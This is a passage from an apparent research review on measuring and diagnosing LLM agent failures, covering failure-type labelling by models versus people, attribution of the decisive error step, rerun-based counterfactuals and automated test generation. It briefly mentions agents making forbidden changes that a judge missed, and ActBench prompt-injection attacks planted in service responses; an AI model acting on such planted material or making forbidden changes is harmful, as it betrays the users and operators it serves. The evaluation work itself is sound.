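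Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions, word for word, that the human reviewers had received. On the 106 answers that could be compared, its kappa with the second group of reviewers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between people. It found Collapse in 44.3% of the answers, also close to the human rates. Because the model and the answers were the same, the instructions must explain most of the original gap. With the new instructions, the model agreed less with its own earlier labels (kappa 0.197) than with either group of reviewers.

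The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original prompt counted details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' instructions covered only noticing. The original prompt also asked for evidence of every failure type, which may encourage a model to find some, while the reviewers answered one yes-or-no question. The reviewers had a worked example, and the inspector had been told to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Both groups of reviewers saw the same example, and may have agreed partly because it steered them to the same narrow reading.

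Checking the inspector against a second model would have been misleading. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.333 with the inspector but no more than 0.090 with either group of people. The two models differed from the human reading in some of the same ways.

### The faulty translation

The inspector found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of reviewers. Beesetty split the results by language and found that almost all of the excess came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Bengali and Telugu appeared in only one round of the test, which contained two problems. The ratio was 4.18 in that round and 1.17 outside it.

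Reading the two problems revealed a mistake in the benchmark. In the English text, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The reference answer, 89%, counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted, but someone reading only the Bengali or Chinese text would get 11%. All twelve models scored zero in both languages on this round.

Many of these models had correctly solved the problem they were given, but the inspector compared their work with the answer to a different problem. It found Collapse in 27 of the 32 affected answers, while one group of reviewers found it in 4 and the other in 8. One reviewer, who didn't know the inspector's verdicts, wrote that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the text didn't mention spots.

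An automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation had missed this because all the numbers were still there. It did catch another problem in the Chinese text, where a missing quantity changed the answer from 40 empty flats to 500. The faulty translations explain only part of the excess. In the same round, the inspector also found Collapse far more often than people did in the languages with intact text, although most of those answers were in Telugu, which Beesetty had reviewed personally.

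Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates between models. Evaluators should rerun the classifier with its tests in a different order, report how many failures fit more than one category, and have people label a sample that includes difficult cases. If the classifier consistently uses a label more often than people do, evaluators should read the items that account for the difference before calling it a bias.

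The advice about difficult cases comes from an interim sample of six languages. Rates of Collapse in that sample had been similar, 62.1% for the inspector and 58.6% for human reviewers, because the first reviews to come back were for languages in which the models did best.

This is a small study by one author, with one taxonomy and eight underlying problem structures, all in school maths. Each language had one reviewer per round, so a strict reviewer would look the same as a difficult language. The low agreement on individual answers doesn't prove that a ranking of models by failure rate would change, because the sample was too small to test that. The effect of test order is better supported, because it follows from simple counting and will appear wherever categories overlap and a classifier takes the first match.

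### How other taxonomies compare

Several other studies have measured agreement both between people and between people and a model:

| Taxonomy | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Beesetty's Collapse category | 0.659 | 0.07 to 0.09 with the original prompt; 0.54 to 0.64 with the reviewers' instructions |
| Harbor-Index, agent failures | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Failures in agent workflows | 0.65 and 0.72 | 0.81 and 0.72 |
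| MAST, failures in teams of agents | 0.88 | 0.77 |

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that runs agents on many benchmarks, gives the most detail on how a model's failure labels were brought closer to people's. Two panels of three annotators applied 18 categories to 182 failed runs. Six categories did badly and were left out of the main results. The project then spent 14 rounds rewriting the remaining definitions so that the model's labels would agree more with the human ones. The agreement score of 0.51 is probably a little too high, because the project measured it on the same runs that had guided the rewriting.

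Small changes in wording had large effects. For runs that ended because the agent ran out of time, a short definition gave a kappa of 0.48. With a longer definition that gave this category priority over others, the model never chose it and kappa fell to 0. The definitions also include rules for choosing between categories. If an agent saw its tests pass but still failed, the label depends on whether the tests came with the task or the agent wrote them. Two of the original categories describe an agent that announces its next step and stops before taking it. One panel never used the second, probably because the first already covered those cases. The model was reliable enough on only six categories to report them separately.

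Rewriting definitions can improve agreement between people as well. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), the source of the third row, began with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents doing research projects, three experts reached 0.85 after five rounds of labelling and revising the taxonomy. High agreement after this kind of revision shows that people who have worked out the category boundaries together can apply them consistently, but a different group might have chosen other boundaries and agreed equally well.

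Some categories are hard to label consistently even when carefully defined. The experts in the AutoResearch study agreed more easily on failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the agent's report, than on those that required them to judge the quality of the agent's thinking. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of agent teams and chose exactly the same set of categories for 52% of them. Agreement was lowest for the category covering agents that repeat themselves or stop making progress, with a kappa of 0.374.

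The most encouraging results come from MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports the agreement (kappa) between MAST's expert annotators, and *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports it between MAST's model and the experts. *Ask Your Advisor* also applied MAST to its own agents, and the model chose the same main label as a person 87.5% of the time. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work together, developed its own categories. People agreed on the definitions before a model was adjusted to follow them, and experts agreed with the model on 48 of 50 runs.

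The last two figures are raw agreement, which can overstate reliability. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two LLM judges agreed 80% of the time on whether faulty reasoning had caused a failure, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17. There is no evidence that the problem is as severe in *CooperBench*, but calculating kappa would show whether it is.

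Good agreement between people doesn't guarantee that models will apply the categories well. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, studied how storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory affects its reasoning. Two people sorted 300 answers into six categories with a kappa of 0.906. On a separate sample of 600, two LLM judges agreed on 71.3% overall, but on none of the 36 cases of "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning.

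One of the study's main findings is that this same category fell from 15.8% of one model's wrong answers to almost none. Oladri and colleagues mark the category as less certain. Because the judges never agreed on it, the fall is weak evidence that the model's reasoning changed.

### Repeated runs and larger samples

A model can produce much the same taxonomy when it is run again, though this is the easiest test of stability to pass. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) had Llama 3.3 build a taxonomy of reasoning habits, rather than failures, five times with different random seeds. The five runs produced 93 descriptions, which fell into 17 themes, and most of the themes appeared in at least four runs.

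That is weaker evidence about whether it would put the same traces under the same headings, and no evidence about whether the headings are right. Im's customer-service judge, for example, was very consistent but missed every confirmed forbidden change.

Labels that do well in a small test can also do worse on a full dataset. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label about 3,000 emails in which members of a software foundation discussed its projects. The six labels had F1 scores of 0.74 to 1.00 on a test set. When a researcher checked 60 of the emails that GPT-4o had given each label, 8% to 54% were mislabeled, depending on the label.

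Part of the reason is that the test set was deliberately built with many positive examples. Suppose the shop's model catches every skipped check but also flags 10% of the other traces. In a test set of 50 traces with a skipped check and 50 without, it flags 55, and 5 of those are wrong. In 1,000 ordinary traces, 50 of them with a skipped check, it flags 145, and 95 of those are wrong.

Dunivin and colleagues added a second step, in which GPT-4o reread each flagged email and the reason for its label, then confirmed or withdrew the label. They based the instructions for this step on the mistakes the researcher had found. F1 rose by between 0.04 and 0.25, and the two lowest-scoring labels rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and from 0.55 to 0.79.

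### Consistent labels with the wrong meaning

Unreliable labels can still be useful for comparing totals if the mistakes roughly cancel out. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) labels failed runs with fixed rules and uses the labels only to compare overall patterns. The rules matched the majority verdict of three models in 77% of the cases where they could be compared. But mistakes that all go in one direction don't cancel out, and raters who make the same mistakes may agree closely with each other.

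Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdraws an earlier claim because the judge counted agents' reports of a teammate's mistake as hallucinations. In the experiments, teams of three agents planned a trip together, and one agent in each team had the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, the judge's hallucination score rose from 0.289 to 0.554, apparently because the mistake was spreading. However, the judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent had noticed the mistake and wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

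Three models from different companies then relabelled the messages, separating errors that an agent stated as its own from errors it reported as someone else's. They agreed well on which errors were an agent's own (kappa 0.763). Rodrigues still found most of the original increase, 0.200, when counting both kinds of error, but the change was −0.021, too small to distinguish from zero, when counting only an agent's own. Teammates who had been exposed to the wrong destination attributed it to another source in 49 of their 50 messages. The original score was clearly measuring something other than the spread of false beliefs, although no person has yet checked these labels and some later runs found a small increase.

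## From the type of a failure to its cause

Even a label that every rater agrees on may describe something that happened in a failed run without explaining why the run failed. Failure attribution means identifying the step or component that caused a failure. Researchers usually define the cause as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and call this step the decisive error. For a trace with steps 1 to T, it is

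t* = min{ t : step t is wrong, and the run would succeed if step t were right }

The agent carries on from the corrected step, so everything after it may change as well.

Take another refund at the shoe shop:

1. A customer asks to return some brown boots.
2. The assistant looks up the account, which shows brown boots that arrived 45 days ago and black boots that arrived 10 days ago.
3. The assistant notes that the boots arrived 10 days ago.
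4. It concludes that they are within the 30-day limit.
5. It issues the refund without reviewing its work.

The label "no final review" would accurately describe this trace, but the missing review may not have caused the failure. Suppose the assistant almost never reviews its work, and most of its refunds are correct anyway. Suppose also that a review would only compare the 10 days in its notes with the 30-day limit. Then the decisive error is at step 3, because reading the right line there would have stopped the refund, and adding a review at step 5 would not.

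This can happen with published taxonomies too. MAST's categories, which Cemri and colleagues derived from 150 traces, include failures to verify results. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues also found these failures to be frequent in successful runs. Cemri and colleagues did test changes to the design of agent teams, with gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. Those gains are evidence for the design changes, but they don't show that the label on any particular trace identifies the cause of the failure.

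Counts of labels can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed ActBench, a collection of runs in which attackers plant material meant to make an agent do something unsafe. The planted material reached the agent through a response from an outside service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify were set up to deliver it that way. The high share is therefore not evidence that such responses are the main weakness. After adjusting for the kind of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, they found an odds ratio of 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data don't show that service responses are more dangerous than local files.

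### Finding the step by reading the trace

The benchmark Who&When made failure attribution a standard task in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators read each log, named one responsible agent and one decisive step, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The best method at the time found the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

TRAIL, the dataset that Yehudai and colleagues used to test CLEAR, is from the same year. Its annotators marked errors within each trace and sorted them into types of reasoning, planning and execution error. The models of the time did very badly at this kind of debugging, according to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026). Unlike in Who&When, the errors in TRAIL need not be decisive, since an agent may mistype a search, notice and search again.

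Finding the decisive step is hard partly because the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). But some of the early failures to find it came from how the task was presented to the model. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the harder part of Who&When from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps in the log and reminding the model of the guidance the annotators had followed.

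The labels were also less solid than they looked. Ma and colleagues reread 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the other 15 runs but in only 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain runs, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, the blame was shared. One coordinating agent, for example, told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step at all. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

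*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* goes further and argues that language models have a poor reputation at this task largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. That seems too generous for long traces, where current models still do poorly, but some failures don't have a single decisive step. If a customer asks for a refund and a change of address and the assistant gets both wrong, correcting either mistake alone may still leave a failed run, in which case no step meets the definition of a decisive step.

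### Errors planted on purpose

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, avoid the uncertain labels by creating the failures themselves. They start with a successful run, replay it exactly up to a chosen step, insert one realistic error, and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the result only if the run now fails. This gave them 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, involving text, images and video. Each label records the agent, the step and one of 17 kinds of error. The dataset's documentation lists these kinds, which include numerical errors, drifting from the goal and relying too much on other agents. In one run, an agent in a simulated house has to put a mobile phone in a desk, and the label records a reasoning error at step 6.

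These labels are better supported than a reader's opinion, because the same run succeeded without the error. But agents vary from run to run, so some runs may have failed after the planted error for an unrelated reason. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, ran eight methods on all of Who&When and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. These are the results for four of them, all using the model GLM-5.2 (% correct):

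| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace in one prompt | 62.5 | 17.9 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| One step at a time | 46.7 | 27.2 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Repeatedly halving the trace | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

With the same model and the same simple method, step accuracy is 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro, so comparing the 14.2% from 2025 with a score from Who&When Pro would not show how much models have improved. The runs in Who&When Pro contain a planted error, while those in Who&When failed naturally and have labels based on human judgement. Who&When Pro also accepts more than one answer for some runs, and its traces are shorter. When Deng and colleagues divided the traces by length, a middle group had 6 to 8 steps in Who&When Pro and 11 to 32 in Who&When. A random guess would pick the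 right step about 14% of the time in a 7-step trace and about 3% of the time in a 29-step trace.

Exact matching is also harsher on Who&When. Given the whole trace in one prompt, GLM-5.2 came within one step of the label in 46.7% of runs, so many of its wrong answers were off by only one step. The benchmark counts such an answer as wrong, but a developer reading the trace would probably find the error from it.

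### How good current methods are

Models have made real progress on Who&When itself. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models for the failing step. On the benchmark's short traces, which average 9 steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 50.8%. On the long traces, which average 29 steps, both scored 35.7% and the older Opus 4.8 scored 39.3%. The percentages imply a test set of only 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by a single trace. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of the long traces, a much easier task because one agent may be responsible for many steps.

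DeFA reaches its higher scores by working out which earlier results each step used. A model then picks out suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses the decisive error. In one run from Who&When, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*. An assistant left that film out when it compared the rankings at step 16, so the total at step 19 was five instead of six. DeFA chose step 16 as the decisive error, as the annotators had.

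Much of DeFA's advantage comes from the links between steps that show how errors spread. When Deng and colleagues removed these links but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Even with the links, accuracy was only 17.2% on traces of 33 to 130 steps. On Who&When Pro, DeFA named the right kind of error in 41.0% of runs, about half its score for finding the step where the error occurred.

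Zheng and colleagues tested whether models might detect the failing step without reporting it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to score each step of a trace. With the small model Qwen 7B, the probe found the failing step in 47.6% of short traces, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. They then strengthened the influence of the parts of the model that tended to focus on the failing step, which raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30.2%.

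They conclude that models have more information about failures than their answers contain. The improvement in the model's own answers supports this, but the probe's advantage is harder to interpret. Unlike the prompted models, the probe was trained on labelled traces from the same benchmark, so it may have picked up patterns in the labels, such as where in a trace the error usually falls. The experiments with internal activity also used only models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.

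### Rerunning the agent with one thing changed

All the methods so far look for the cause by reading, and some also have a model predict whether a hypothetical correction would work. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from a user's complaint, have a model propose up to four repairs, and have a model judge whether each would solve the problem. They call these static interventions because the agent never runs again. DeFA's final stage also asks a model whether a correction would have led to success. These predictions may be good, but neither method checks them by rerunning the agent.

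Ma and colleagues' DoVer tests a suggested cause of failure by making a change and rerunning the agents. It divides a long trace into separate attempts at the task, and a model suggests a faulty step in each. Another prompt turns the suggestion into an edit, such as a clearer instruction to one agent or a revised plan. DoVer keeps everything before that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. If the task now succeeds, the result supports the suggested cause. If the agents follow the edit and still fail, the suggestion was probably wrong.

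DoVer turned 18% of failures into successes on a set of web tasks, 28% on a set of general assistant tasks, and 49% on maths problems with a different agent framework. On the first two sets, it could confirm or reject between 30% and 60% of the suggested causes. DoVer only edits messages and plans, so it can't fix some failures, such as when a browsing agent fails because it has no way to search within a page.

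A successful rerun can also be luck. The effect of a change is

effect = P(success | step changed) − P(success | rerun without the change)

Suppose the shop reruns the boots conversation from step 3 unchanged, and the assistant reads the right line in 12 of 20 attempts. One success after an edit would then be very little evidence that the edit helped. The shop would have good evidence if the assistant succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the edit.

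Two other methods include comparisons of this kind. REFLECT adds a repair message to a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. It also tries a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step, since any extra message might make an agent more careful. Causal Agent Replay can change an action, a tool's response, the history or the agent's instructions at a chosen step. It holds the earlier actions fixed, runs the agent forward many times and reports how often each outcome occurs. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the tool's developer has validated it on only two artificial examples with known causes, so nobody yet knows how well it works on real failures.

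### The argument for executed counterfactuals

Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at Salesforce, want reruns to become the standard of evidence. Their argument has four premises:

1. To claim that an agent failed because of something in its history is to claim that it would have behaved differently without it.
2. A finished transcript records only what happened, so a reader cannot use it to separate a cause from something that occurred alongside the failure.
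3. Testing the claim therefore requires a second run, in which the same agent continues from the same point with a history that differs only in the suspected cause.
4. The comparison is sound only if the restored point matches the original, and someone has to measure whether it does.

They conclude that a causal claim about an agent's history should be backed by running the alternative, called an executed counterfactual. They also accept claims from a less demanding method if its developers have checked it against a representative set of failures with tested causes.

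Few people would dispute that a causal claim is about what would have happened otherwise, since Who&When and its successors define the decisive error this way. The claim about transcripts is more debatable, because reading one is sometimes enough. In the film example, adding the missing film to the comparison gives six by counting, so a rerun would add little. Reading is much less reliable for predicting how an agent would have behaved, such as whether a warning at step 3 would have made the shop's assistant look again.

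Changing only the suspected cause of a failure can reveal things that labeling the failure would not. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers gave models an identically worded wrong claim, presented either as the model's own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from another source. Someone reading the original transcripts might have written "failed to notice the error" and missed how much the claim's source mattered.

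Changing only one thing can also be hard. If the shop's assistant has already paid the refund, deleting the mistake from the conversation leaves the money with the customer. The assistant then continues with a history and a database that could never have occurred together naturally. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the shop would have to restart from before the payment or correct the database as well.

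### Snapshots that don't replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well a saved state reproduces the original run. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment where they could make tool calls fail at random, and saved 24 states partway through tasks. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. They restored each state, confirmed that it matched the saved one, and started the random number generator with the same seed as the live run.

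The restored runs still diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that determines which tool calls fail, but the live run had already used some of those numbers when Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state. The restored run started the sequence again from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

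Only comparing a restored copy with the live run, or with a rerun from the beginning, revealed the problem. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed it, because five copies of each snapshot started from the same wrong position and agreed in all 24 states.

The final grade never changed, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might try something else after a failed call, so the divergence could matter more in practice, but the experiment doesn't measure this. It shows that a saved state can pass an exact check and still leave out something that affects the run.

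Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of four repeated calls gave the same response, while all 34 did on a system they controlled. With a hosted model, the practical alternative is to run each version many times and compare their success rates. This takes more calls but doesn't require reproducing every random event.

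Hardly anyone currently meets the full standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no method, including DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay, that reports how closely its restored runs match the originals. They haven't themselves applied the standard to an agent's failures either. They have proposed an experiment to separate the effects of past errors, the source of those errors and the length of the history, but they haven't run it.

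### When a rough diagnosis is enough

A developer could reply that the shop needs a repair that works, not proof of what caused a bad refund. The shop can test the repair directly, ideally on cases it didn't use during development. Ma and colleagues take this view. DoVer's first diagnosis doesn't have to be precise, because the rerun will show whether acting on it helps.

Deng and colleagues have some evidence for this. They used DeFA's diagnoses of failed spreadsheet tasks to improve an agent's written instructions, then tested the agent on 100 other tasks. In four combinations of model and starting instructions, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original improvement method's diagnoses. In the best case, it was 78% rather than 63%. DeFA's diagnoses were evidently good enough to improve the instructions, even though it misidentifies the faulty step in nearly half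 of Who&When's traces.

This is a good reason not to require an executed counterfactual before every repair. But it also means that a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis. The shop could add code that checks the delivery date before any refund, which would work whether the assistant had misread the date or never looked it up. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each make the same failed run succeed. A team that has tested only the repair can report that bad refunds have stopped, but not that misread dates caused 40% of them.

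That matters when the team uses such percentages to decide what to work on next or to compare two models. It also matters when the cause lies outside the agent's steps. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviews a large body of research and practice and finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. For example, the shop's order tool might list deliveries without showing which boots were which. A method that must attribute the failure to one step would still pick the assistant's note at step 3. A new line in the prompt might then reduce mistakes with refunds while the tool kept causing them with exchanges.

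## Writing new test cases from known weaknesses

A team can write new tests for a failure mode before it knows the cause. If the shoe shop's assistant has refunded old boots a few times, more test conversations about late returns will show how often this happens and under what circumstances. A generator model can quickly write hundreds of such tests, but a test isn't necessarily good just because the assistant fails it.

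### What a generated test needs

A useful test has a realistic input, a correct expected answer, and some relevance to what people use the system for, and it provides information that the existing tests don't.

Generators can get the expected answer wrong. Suppose a policy allows refunds within 30 days, and a test has boots arriving on 1 March and a customer asking for a refund on 31 March. Only 30 days have passed, but the generator counts 31 and lists a refusal as the expected answer. An assistant that follows the policy pays the refund and fails the test. The missing spots in Beesetty's translated maths problem had the same effect on twelve models.

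In another test, the customer asks for a refund on boots "delivered 45 days ago, which is outside your 30-day limit". Few real customers argue against their own request. The message also gives the assistant the delivery date it would normally have to look up, so a pass would not show whether it skips checks.

A question about who invented the Wellington boot could have a correct answer and sound like something a person would ask, but the shop has little reason to care whether its assistant knows the answer. Fifty late-return tests that differ only in the colour of the boots will nearly always pass or fail together, so they are little more useful than one. Adding a late return paid for with two cards would be more useful because it tests a different situation.

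Wrong expected answers are especially troublesome when a tool searches for failures. They make good answers look like failures, so a search that keeps every test the target model fails will collect these faulty tests along with the ones that reveal real weaknesses.

### From templates to automated search

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, had people write sentence templates with blanks for software to fill in. Some of its tests needed no answer key. For instance, a program that rates the mood of a review should give the same rating if only a person's name changes. AdaTest (2022) added a language model that suggested tests similar to earlier failures, and a person picked out the valid ones. That year, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write and filter whole datasets of evaluation questions.

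AutoDetect (2024) automated more of the cycle. In the version that Huang and colleagues built to compare with ProbeLLM, a judge scores the target model's answers from 1 to 5. Another model groups the low-scoring questions into topics, and a generator writes three harder questions on each topic. The cycle runs for at most three rounds.

Tests for code have an advantage, because running a correct program gives the expected output. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected 500 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and 100,000 wrong solutions by contestants. They kept only problems for which ten correct solutions gave identical outputs.

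With 20 test inputs per problem, the best model, Qwen3-32B, caught 95.7% of the wrong solutions, while human experts caught 97.2%. When the model had to expose the fault in a particular solution with a single input, it succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the experts. The human figures come from two people working on 20 problems, and the models are now well out of date, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest. The difference between the two tasks is more useful because it shows that a large, varied set of tests can catch faults that a model could not have targeted individually.

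### How ProbeLLM searches

ProbeLLM, whose clustering method is described above, treats test writing as a search with a limited budget. It starts with questions from a benchmark that the target model got wrong. Each question becomes a node in a tree, and new questions written from it become its children. This search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs have long used to choose moves.

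ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, uses two trees. In the broad tree, called Macro, the generator writes questions on new topics. ProbeLLM periodically clusters the questions it has explored, takes the most central question from each cluster, and prompts the generator to write about something different from all of them. In the local tree, called Micro, the generator makes small changes to one question, such as replacing a name or a quantity. For the shoe shop, a broad step might go from late refunds to gift cards, and a local step might change boots delivered 45 days ago to sandals delivered 31 days ago.

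Each round has the same steps:

1. ProbeLLM chooses the broad or the local tree.
2. It moves down the tree, choosing the highest-scoring child each time, until it reaches a question with room for another child.
3. The generator writes a new question from that one.
4. The generator uses tools to find or check the correct answer. It can run Python for calculations and search the web for facts.
5. The target model answers, and a judge compares its answer with the reference.
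6. ProbeLLM updates the counts for every question on the path it took.

If the generator's Python code fails, the generator receives the error message and can try again up to three times. If the code still fails, ProbeLLM discards the question and doesn't count it against the budget.

The selection rule balances areas that have already produced failures against areas that ProbeLLM has hardly explored. For a child v of a question u,

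score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of new questions that ProbeLLM has written from v or its descendants, and E(v) is how many of them the target model got wrong, so the first term is a failure rate. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as ProbeLLM tries v more often. The weight β sets how much the bonus counts. When N(v) is 0, the formula uses 1 instead.

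Suppose ProbeLLM has visited a parent question 20 times and is choosing between three of its children:

| Child | Failure rate | Bonus before weighting | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 4 tries | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| 2 failures in 10 tries | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Never tried | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.87 |

With a weight of 1, ProbeLLM picks the untried child. If the first two questions written from it are both easy for the target model, its score falls to 1.24 and the search returns to the child with three failures. With a weight of 0.5, ProbeLLM picks the child with three failures from the start. The choice changes at a weight of about 0.87.

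ProbeLLM uses the same kind of rule to choose between the two trees. How often it chose each tree varied widely between models and benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this split and the share of failures.

### What the search found

Huang and colleagues ran 100 rounds from each of five benchmarks on twelve target models, using GPT-5.2 to generate the questions. The share of generated questions that a target got wrong ranged from 31% for gpt-oss-20b in one search to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B in another. Each test cost about 5 to 10 cents on average, so 500 tests of one model would cost less than $50.

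On Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM had a higher error rate than AutoDetect from every starting benchmark:

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 45% | 75% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (reading and inference) | 38% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 78% |

The comparison is rough because Huang and colleagues wrote this version of AutoDetect themselves and ran it with a different procedure and budget. They present the results only as a reference point. Faulty questions could also raise the error rate, though their annotators rated ProbeLLM's questions as clearer and more often correct than AutoDetect's.

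In the human audit described in the paper's Appendix C.3, annotators accepted 93.6% of the reference answers, and they judged the same share of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous. They also agreed with every verdict they checked from the automatic judge. Huang and colleagues don't report how many questions the annotators saw, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are.

Even with an audit result of 93.6%, the remaining 6.4% of questions could account for a much larger share of the failures. If those questions all have wrong reference answers and the target model fails every one, they would make up about a fifth of the failures for a model with a 31% error rate, but only about 7% for one with a 90% error rate. Checking failures before acting on them is therefore more important when the target model is better.

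There is also some evidence that the tests were new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures formed 2 clusters on the existing benchmarks and 11 on ProbeLLM's questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 4 and 19. When Huang and colleagues clustered an equal mix of failures from the two sources, few clusters contained failures from both. However, the clusters partly follow topic, and the broad search deliberately looks for new topics, so some of the new clusters may be the same mistakes on new topics.

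The audit does not show whether the tests are relevant to actual use. A question about a narrow area of spectroscopy can have a correct answer even if no user of a particular product would ask it.

### What a 75% error rate means

Llama 3.1 8B got 75% of the questions wrong in the search that began from HellaSwag. ProbeLLM searched for questions the model would get wrong, so this figure is not an estimate of the model's error rate in ordinary use.

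Suppose the shoe shop's generator writes 100 refund requests that don't mention a delivery date, and the assistant fails 75 of them. Suppose also that it fails 1% of all other conversations. The overall failure rate is

Σ (share of conversations of each type × failure rate for that type)

The shop has 5,000 conversations a day, and the result depends heavily on how many of them are requests of this kind:

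| Such requests per day | Failures among them | Other failures | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 4 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 50 | about 38 | about 50 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 40 | 15.8% |

All three are consistent with the same 75% on the generated tests. The shop would have to check a random sample of its real conversations to find out which is closest. Even then, the calculation is only right if the 100 generated requests are typical of their kind. That is unlikely with an adaptive search, which generates more requests like those that have already caused failures.

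The choice of generator also affects the rate. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the questions, ProbeLLM's average error rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 31%, and with Llama 3.3 70B it was 56%. Llama may have found more weaknesses or written more faulty questions, but the target model was the same. (A generator may also favour its own model family, which is the subject of the next section.)

Selecting tests by their results can make an unchanged system appear to improve. Suppose the assistant fails each of 100 tests 20% of the time because its answers vary. The shop runs them once and keeps the 20 that failed. If it runs those 20 again without changing anything, only about 4 will fail, and it may look as if someone has fixed 80% of the problems. Running each test several times before deciding whether to keep it reduces this effect.

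### Building queries from chosen dimensions

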